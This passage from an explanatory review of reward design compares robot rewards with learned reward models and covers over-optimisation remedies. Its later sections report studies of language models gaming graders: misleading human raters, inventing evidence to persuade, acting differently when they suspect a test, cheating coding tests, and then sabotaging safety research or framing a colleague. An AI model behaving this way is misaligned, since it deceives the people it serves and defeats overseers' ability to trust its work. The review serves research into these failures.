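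The networks came closest to the best policy, which plans several calls ahead, when they were trained on the outcome reward alone. A process reward for the immediate gain from each call brought them closest to a short-sighted strategy that considers only the next result. For example, an agent with manuals for two similar machines may need to find out which machine it has before it can choose the right manual. That first lookup doesn't answer the question the agent was asked, so a reward for immediate gain gives it little or no credit.

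The researchers gave a third group of networks a potential-based reward to which they had added disturbances. These changed the individual rewards but cancelled out over the episode, and the networks stayed close to the best policy.

The researchers then varied how much credit a call received for later gains, from 0 (none) to 1 (full credit). The networks switched from mostly short-sighted choices to mostly far-sighted ones between 0.5 and 0.7. The reward stopped favouring any wrong action in the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95. A process reward can therefore be slightly wrong at each step and still teach the right behaviour, as long as the totals rank the actions correctly.

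A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome and immediate rewards when the researchers described the tools in ordinary sentences. They did not try the potential-based reward on this model. The tasks were small, and the errors in the rewards were of a kind that cancels exactly, unlike a learned scorer's errors.

### Are step rewards worth their cost?

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it as the language model changes requires extra machinery. With rule-based rewards in its reasoning stage, R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, OpenAI's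 leading reasoning model at the time.

Later work answers some of these objections. Setlur and colleagues split solutions at line breaks, Ai and colleagues split them at uncertain tokens, and neither group judges correctness by counting successful completions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* does not require training a separate scorer, though it still requires running a language model to rate the steps. But Cheng and colleagues confirmed the objection about reward hacking, which they saw in every run that relied on their process reward model alone.

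The best argument for step rewards is faster learning. Cheng's models needed about 30% of the updates, and Setlur's learned five to six times as fast. Neither figure includes the work of producing the labels, whether with human raters or millions of completions. Ai and colleagues report 17% more training time than the same method without intermediate segments. Their model's solutions are also about 30% shorter, so in a widely used product, the computation saved could quickly exceed the extra computation spent on training.

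Step rewards can also help with problems that a model almost never solves. With Setlur's reward and a search guided by step scores, a model solved, in 16 or 32 attempts, many problems that its earlier version had failed to solve in 256. Step rewards can't help if every completion fails, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzle.

The evidence that step rewards improve final accuracy is weaker. Training with Cheng's process-only reward gave accuracy one point higher than training with the verifier on the main model, but 0.3 points lower on the smallest. For mathematics and programming with reliable automatic checks, a team could reasonably start with the outcome reward and add step rewards if learning is too slow or solutions are too long. Step rewards are easier to justify on websites, where an attempt takes many actions and the final check is itself a fallible model. None of the comparisons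 gives both approaches the same total budget with labels included, so we don't yet know how much computing step rewards save.

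## Optimising against a learned reward model

When a robot games a hand-written reward, the fault is usually in a specific line of code. A reward model learned from people's choices between answers has no such line. It picks up whatever patterns separate preferred answers from rejected ones, including some unrelated to quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

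### Accurate on the data and wrong elsewhere

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a prompt with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first and second answers 49% of the time each and the third 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

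This reward model looks good on the starting model's answers. Its scores correlate at 0.82 with true quality, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. All its mistakes involve the rare third answer, which has the highest score.

Training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

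The average is over the trained model's answers. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL | Average score | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Heavy penalty (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
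| Light penalty (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little training improves the policy by mostly replacing the second answer with the first. More training moves it to the third answer, which was rare in the reward model's training data. If the third answer were a hundred times rarer at the start, the reward model's accuracy would rise to 99.9%, but a policy trained without a penalty would still end up giving that answer every time.

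Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's true return and the best possible one. A low enough test error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises distance from the starting model.

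### Measuring the decline

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because asking people to judge answers throughout training would be expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

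They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both values. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

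Larger reward models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but reached its peak at about the same distance, whereas larger networks in Pan's experiments often exploited flaws more. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model.

They found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

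best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, although a plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Under this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%, and doubling the data justifies moving only about 0.7 further in KL divergence. They tested the formula by selecting and reweighting answers, so it still needs testing in a training run.

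Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did run reinforcement learning, with small models and a standard KL penalty. They measured how much of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score:

unearned share = 1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing.

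The two proxies were equally accurate on test data but had very different faults. The one built on Qwen gave high scores to confident details. Language models trained on it made up facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The one built on Llama gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent. Models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. No one had asked for either habit, and the accuracy figure did not reveal them.

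Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits them too.

### Putting a ceiling on the score

Many robot rewards use functions such as tanh, which level off, so no single term can grow without limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried the same idea on a learned score. They compared each answer with a reference answer from the starting model and used

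reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model prefers the new answer. It levels off as the new answer's lead grows, so raising that lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each version of the reward. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, with a correction for length.

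| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0% |
| Score from a reward model that averages the weights of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Bounded formula above | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits rise along with the average score. A fixed ceiling did reduce the problem in a separate test.

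The bounded formula can't correct a wrong ranking. With one reference answer, it ranks all answers to a prompt in the same order as the original score and only weakens the reward for pushing a high score higher. Fu and colleagues accordingly report little improvement in the best version saved during training. The main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. One of the four base models they tried, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse even without the bound.

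*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) instead adds a learned term to the reward. The term is 0.3 times the output of a small network trained on 64 kinds of task to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on a standard benchmark rose from 84.3% to 90.8%.

Chu argues that the extra term leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a sum of differences in potential. But the formula doesn't set the potential to 0 when the answer ends, so the term can change which answer scores best, and it acts as a second learned reward model. This may well be useful, but Chu didn't track a gold score during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the term delays over-optimisation.

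### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation. In experiments by Gao et al., it worked like early stopping, because policies that had moved equally far from their starting point got the same gold score with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Correlated Proxies* compares the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

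χ² = average of (probability now ÷ probability at the start) − 1

An answer that training has made 100 times more likely contributes 4.6 to the average used in the KL divergence but 100 to the average used in χ², so χ² discourages unusual answers much more strongly. In a language-model experiment, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training lowered this to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to a slightly higher 16.94 with the best χ² penalty.

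The χ² version comes with a guarantee. If the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with each gain in standard deviations. In the three-answer example, the heavily penalised policy has a χ² of 0.66, and the formula guarantees a rise in quality of at least 0.058. The actual rise is 0.075. The lightly penalised policy has a χ² of 36, and the guarantee is worthless. For a real model, the developer has to estimate r from judgements of the starting model's answers.

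Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In tests across several environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the earlier method. However, a policy trained this cautiously may pass up real improvements that the proxy has scored correctly.

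A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when such errors are common enough to make the error distribution heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined didn't seem to have heavy-tailed errors, but Kwa et al. warn that future ones might.

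### Several reward models, or occasional checks

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make each mistake harder to exploit. Fu's table supports this, since training on the averaged model avoided the collapse. Wang and colleagues got a worse result when they rewarded each answer with the lower of two scores from reward models of different families. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

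| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One reward model | 66.6% |
| Lower of two scores | 61.4% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Gold model checks 2% of answers, with heavy fines | 67.2% |
| Gold model checks 20% of answers, with light fines | 71.4% |
| Gold model checks answers on which two reward models disagree | 73.1% |

Fu's ordinary run collapsed, while Wang's only levelled off, so a more cautious reward had less to prevent in Wang's study. Two reward models trained on the same preferences can also make the same mistakes, and taking the lower of their scores doesn't help when both are wrong.

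In the last three rows, a checked answer received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. The 2% and 20% versions had the same expected penalty, but frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, which let a few answers dominate each training update.

The last row suggests that a second reward model is better used to choose which answers to check. Using disagreement between the models to select about 8% of answers for checking gave the best result, while taking the lower score made the answers worse. A team with a limited number of human judgements could choose answers for review in the same way, although this experiment used a better reward model, rather than people, to check them.

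### A penalty for each known fault

Overlong answers are the best-known fault of policies optimised against a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues explain that this can happen when longer answers in the training data are usually better. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps adding text even when the extra text no longer helps.

Wang tried the obvious remedy, subtracting points for length. The average answer shrank to 152 tokens, but the win rate fell to 60.4%, below training with no remedy. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and used only the quality output. The policy's answers grew to an average length of 3,672, compared with 2,008 with the ordinary score, and its win rate was 0%. A length correction in direct preference training didn't reduce over-optimisation either, and may have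 made it worse.

Penalising one fault leaves the others in place. Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules that delete features such as bold headings, closing summaries and lists of resources, and found that together these accounted for only 6% to 30% of the unearned reward. Including length as a factor raised the total to about half at most. Formatting accounted for 35% with one pairing of models and no more than 4% under the Llama proxy, so a list of penalties that suits one reward model may not suit another.

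Flattery followed a different pattern. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both proxies gave about the same score whether or not the model agreed, while the gold score was clearly lower for agreeing. The starting model already gave in to wrong suggestions, and training hardly changed how often it did, probably because the reward was about the same either way. A penalty for agreeing with users might help, but applying it would require detecting when the user is right.

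### Stopping early and collecting new judgements

Stopping early requires a sign that quality has peaked. In Fu's experiments, the bounded reward gave a usable sign by levelling off while answers were still good, whereas the ordinary score kept climbing. Early stopping matters less when quality stays flat after its peak. In one of Wang's runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so stopping there would have saved computing time without improving the answers.

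A developer can instead collect judgements of the trained model's new answers and refit the reward model. Gao's formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

βd × log k

A second round adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations. Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, and the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice because it discards bad behaviour learned in earlier rounds, but it is somewhat less flexible.

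### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to mark an answer. For a medical question, it might give three points for recommending urgent care and two for asking about current medicines, and subtract two for an unsupported dose. The reward is the total. A rubric is close to the weighted sum in a robot's reward, because a person chooses the terms and can record each one separately. The measurements are less reliable, though, because the language model has to interpret text, whereas the position of a cube can be read directly from a simulator.

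Chu tested an intermediate approach, a "rubric-based ensemble" that adds up the scores from five reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, reasoning and fluency. Replacing a single reward model with this sum raised the benchmark win rate from 84.3% to 88.5% and accuracy on a mathematics test from 44.5% to 51.7%. Splitting the score into named parts seems to help, but the parts are learned models, so the result is weaker evidence about written criteria. Fu and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that applies rubrics to the reasoning in mathematical solutions, because rewarding only the final answer can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach it.

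The faults in learned reward models suggest how a policy could game a rubric. If a criterion requires specific evidence and the marking model can't check facts, a policy can earn the points by inventing a study. Models trained on the Qwen proxy already do this. A long answer can also touch on every criterion without dealing with any properly. A rubric also can't penalise a fault its author didn't think of. This is a serious limit, because eight carefully chosen rules explained less than a third of the unearned reward.

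A rubric makes these faults easier to find. If marks for evidence rise while people's ratings don't, the developer knows which criterion to rewrite. But stricter wording only helps if the marking model can detect whether an answer meets it.

### Editing a formula and editing a model

Both kinds of designer revise the reward after seeing what training produces, but the work is different.

| | Hand-written robot reward | Learned reward model |
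| --- | --- | --- |
| What the designer edits | A weight, formula or condition | The comparisons, the way the model learns from them, or a penalty added to its score |
| Time to see the effect | 15 to 20 minutes for some walking robots, about six hours for a lifting arm, more than a week for Sophy | Refitting the reward model, then a training run that can take hundreds of GPU-hours |
| How to find the cause of a fault | Record each term | Remove a feature from finished answers and score them again |
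| Effect on the rest of the reward | The other formulas stay the same | Other scores may change too |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the figure of hundreds of GPU-hours in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They write that teams therefore test most edits with short runs or not at all. On eight GPUs, 200 GPU-hours of computing takes about a day.

It is hard to trace a fault to one part of a learned reward because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Deleting headers and bold text from answers lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. If the reward were a weighted sum, deleting both would lower the score by 0.202. The score actually fell by 0.485, so lists have no fixed weight that a developer could look up and change.

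Edits can also have unintended effects. The researchers retrained the reward model in eight versions, changing the labels on selected pairs to raise or lower the value it gave to headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. In the two versions that raised the value of summaries and lowered that of headers, answers kept growing until 48% of them hit the length limit in one version and 30% in the other, even though the edits hadn't targeted length.

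The researchers also found a way to predict such effects before training. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. If the longer answers gain more from the change, training should make answers longer:

change in a feature ∝ covariance of the feature with (new score − old score)

The covariance calculation compares answers to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. In the six versions without runaway length, it correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It also explained 82% of the variation in their size after 200 training steps, while a forecast based on the separate value of each feature explained only 50%. When the researchers replaced the reward model with better ones, the covariance calculation still explained 66%.

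Forecasting quality was harder. The same calculation ranked the six edits well by how much unearned reward they produced in the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had largely reversed and the correlation was −0.77, so a team that chose among these edits after a 30-step trial would have picked badly. The order didn't reverse for the better reward models. The researchers suspect that the risky edits are those that lower the value of a common feature, because the policy then moves further from where it started. They recommend repeating the calculation on a version of the policy saved partway through training.

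## Where language agents differ from robots

Unlike a walking robot, which has no concept of a reward and can't argue with the engineer watching it, a language agent can write to persuade, has a good deal of information about how companies test models, and uses the same network for thousands of different tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that under these conditions reward hacking is no longer a set of local bugs. If that is right, much of what robot engineers know about finding and fixing a faulty reward term may not help with language agents.

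### When the only measure is an opinion

Sophy's designers could read lap times from the game, and designers of a walking robot can check whether it fell. There is no comparable measurement for the quality of a long summary or a piece of legal advice. A language agent's reward for such work comes from people's opinions, either directly or through a learned reward model, so training favours answers that people approve of, whether those answers are better or only more convincing.

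Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the difference. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

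| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong results that people accepted, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues contrast this with the boat that circled to hit the same targets. Anyone who watches the boat can see that something is wrong, but a developer who spot-checks a persuasive wrong answer may be persuaded too. Robot teams rely heavily on watching what the policy does, and developers of language agents would then lose that check.

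The result is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut each story to about 480 tokens. By a language model's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. Because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could improve only the policy's arguments.

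They repeated the experiment with a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and allowed some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Even so, the original result now seems to come from a measurement fault much like the one behind Popov's flipped brick, because the reward model lacked the text it needed to check an answer.

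Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products whose developers optimised for user feedback.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made persuasion the whole objective. Their model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence for each. A second model plays a juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The reward is

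final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × (score for correct format)

When a juror started at a probability of 0.1, the smaller of the two main models raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The number of claims the model made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also made up more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although it had not trained on either task.

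Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't favour them over fabrication. The best remedies combined written guidance, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading tactics, so an extra reward term did help. But Wei and colleagues could identify fabrications fairly reliably because each trial came with a full list of evidence, which most conversations lack. The same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would be swayed.

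Some of the made-up claims were not deliberate. As training went on, the prosecutor became worse at recognising claims it had made up, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. Asking a model whether it believes its claims is therefore a poor substitute for checking them.

Robotics tasks don't always have a clean metric either, as with Sophy's sportsmanship, and many language tasks do have a verifier. The problem is worst when a rater sees only part of the evidence and the policy determines which part. This situation is common in language and rare in robotics.

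### One reward for every prompt

Knox and colleagues could test a driving reward by comparing a completed trip, a crash and a parked car. A reward model for a chatbot has to rank responses that include poems, medical advice and computer code, and nobody can list all the outcomes worth comparing.

It is less clear that breadth alone makes a reward easier to game. Wen's question-answering experiment used a general reward model and one trained for the task. Training against them raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about the same amount (23.5 and 24.1 points, respectively). But neither reward model saw the story, so the comparison is weak evidence about breadth.

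Breadth has a clearer effect on testing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. In another experiment, where insecure code made up a fifth of the training data, the rate of such answers was below 0.4% on the standard questions but 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the format of a program.

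These models learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward, so the percentages may not apply to reinforcement learning. With either training method, though, a developer can't test a chatbot on every topic in every format, whereas Sophy's team could race a policy on all three tracks it would use. Robots that work in homes or on open ground will have a similar problem.

A wide range of tasks could also limit the damage, because a trick that works on one kind of prompt gets no reward on the others. Whether hacking spreads to other tasks seems to depend partly on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After training on some of the exploits, Qwen models got better at unfamiliar ones only when the prompt asked them to hack, while GPT-OSS models got better even without being asked.

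### Knowledge that helps and knowledge that harms

Unlike an untrained robot arm, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a broad idea of what people usually want, so designers can leave more unsaid. For example, the model that wrote racing rewards for Ma and colleagues included collisions and track limits, although their brief mentioned neither. But that model was writing a reward, and the example doesn't show how often a model fills in unstated wishes while being trained on a flawed reward. Studies of reward hacking don't measure this well either, because they mostly count the failures.

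A model's knowledge also includes ways to cheat. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking habits that a model learns during fine-tuning grow much stronger once reinforcement learning begins, even in weak models, and carry over to unfamiliar domains. A robot, by contrast, usually has to find a loophole by chance before training can reinforce it.

A developer might hope to prevent this by first teaching the model good habits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a short constitution, which included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then trained it with rewards for breaking those rules.

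One reward favoured answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the rate for models trained on the constitution was 60%. After 120 steps, their rates differed little. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution did not clearly change the delay, so something other than that rule was causing it.

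The other reward came from coding tasks whose tests a model could cheat. Training on this reward raised the original model's hacking rate on a separate set of coding problems from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to hack. But they hacked less than the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training, such as a thank-you note scored by how many words like "grateful" it contained. So some effects of the earlier training persisted where the new reward had not directly countered them.

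A robot would also lose a good starting policy if its reward favoured something else, but robotics has no parallel for the reasoning that came with the change in the language models. The models with a constitution still had their rules, but had learned to argue that the rules didn't cover the request. They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

### Working out what the grader wants

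Language models can also reason about the reward process itself. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training, the model wrote increasingly about how a task might be scored or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests.

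A model can write about a grader without being influenced by it. To test for that influence, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on artificial documents meant to change what they believed. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

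| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint appears very honest or very dishonest depending only on its belief about the grader. In a second experiment, a model trained to hack rewards shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The increase during o3's training varied between tasks, and these checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

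The main safeguard in robotics is to measure the true metric separately from the training reward. This works because a cube-lifting arm moves the same way whether or not anyone records its success rate. The safeguard may fail for a language agent that can recognise when it is being tested. If the agent behaves well because it expects good behaviour to score well, it can pass every test it recognises, and the developer learns little about what it does elsewhere.

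OpenAI's results also give reasons not to overstate the danger. In one scenario, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misbehaviour ended roughly where it started. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations with an internal coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, later training reduced misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. But OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing those thoughts down.

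The tendency has also appeared outside small experiments. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### When gaming one task changes behaviour on others

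*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes that study's method. The researchers told a model about several ways to cheat coding tests, either in its prompt or through artificial documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those cheats worked, and used six evaluations to test it for unrelated misbehaviour.

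The models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. The coding reward did not specify any of these behaviours. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault spreads into broad misbehaviour.

When the prompt described cheating as acceptable during training, the models still cheated but did not go on to misbehave more widely. The code was scored the same way with or without this wording, so a designer who studied only the reward could not have explained the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like someone who breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission learns only a way to pass tests.

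Golechha and colleagues repeated the study with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. In one of the most affected runs, the average rate of misbehaviour over the six evaluations was 12.8%. Nearly all of that came from a scenario in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for a violation, which the model did 65% of the time. The largest model showed little increase in misbehaviour when it learned about the cheats from its prompt. In two of the models, the artificial documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so the reward did not cause all of it.

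*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment. With a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha's team found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training setup.

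Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no documents. They suggest that the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, strengthened it. The model's stated opinion of a reward therefore did not predict how training on that reward would affect it.

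Even a prompt that works may leave some misbehaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues used similar prompts while training models to imitate bad behaviour. The models then did well on standard questions, but a prompt that resembled the training prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples with reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

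OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on o3 at the end of the training stage it studied and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking had stayed very rare during that stage, so there was little of it to spread into other misaligned behaviour. Together, the 2026 results support Anthropic's finding that this spread can happen, but not that it usually happens when a reward can be gamed. Studies that don't find it are also less likely to be published.

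### Could robotics have predicted the spread?

Results from robotics gave good reason to expect that a language agent would cheat on coding tests. A test that accepts a false solution is a flawed proxy for the goal, and Pan's experiments suggested that better agents would find more such flaws. But nothing in the robot results suggests that the same agent would then frame a colleague. The cube-lifting arm has only one task, so its training can't affect how it behaves in unrelated situations.

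The nearest precedent is a video game agent that Højmark and colleagues cite. It was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which worked just as well during training. It kept running right in levels where that no longer led to the coin. This shows that a policy can carry the wrong aim into a new situation, but the agent was still playing the same game, and the mistake didn't make it worse at anything else.

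A fair comparison would need a robot with many skills and some understanding of language, such as one controlled by a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. Researchers could train it on a reward it can game in one task, then see whether it starts to cheat or cause damage in others. They could repeat the training with an instruction that permits the shortcut, to see whether framing matters for robots too. No published study seems to have directly tested whether reward hacking spreads in robots as it sometimes does in language models. Even if a robot showed no spread, the result would be inconclusive, because the robot might have learned too little about cheating to connect one kind with another.
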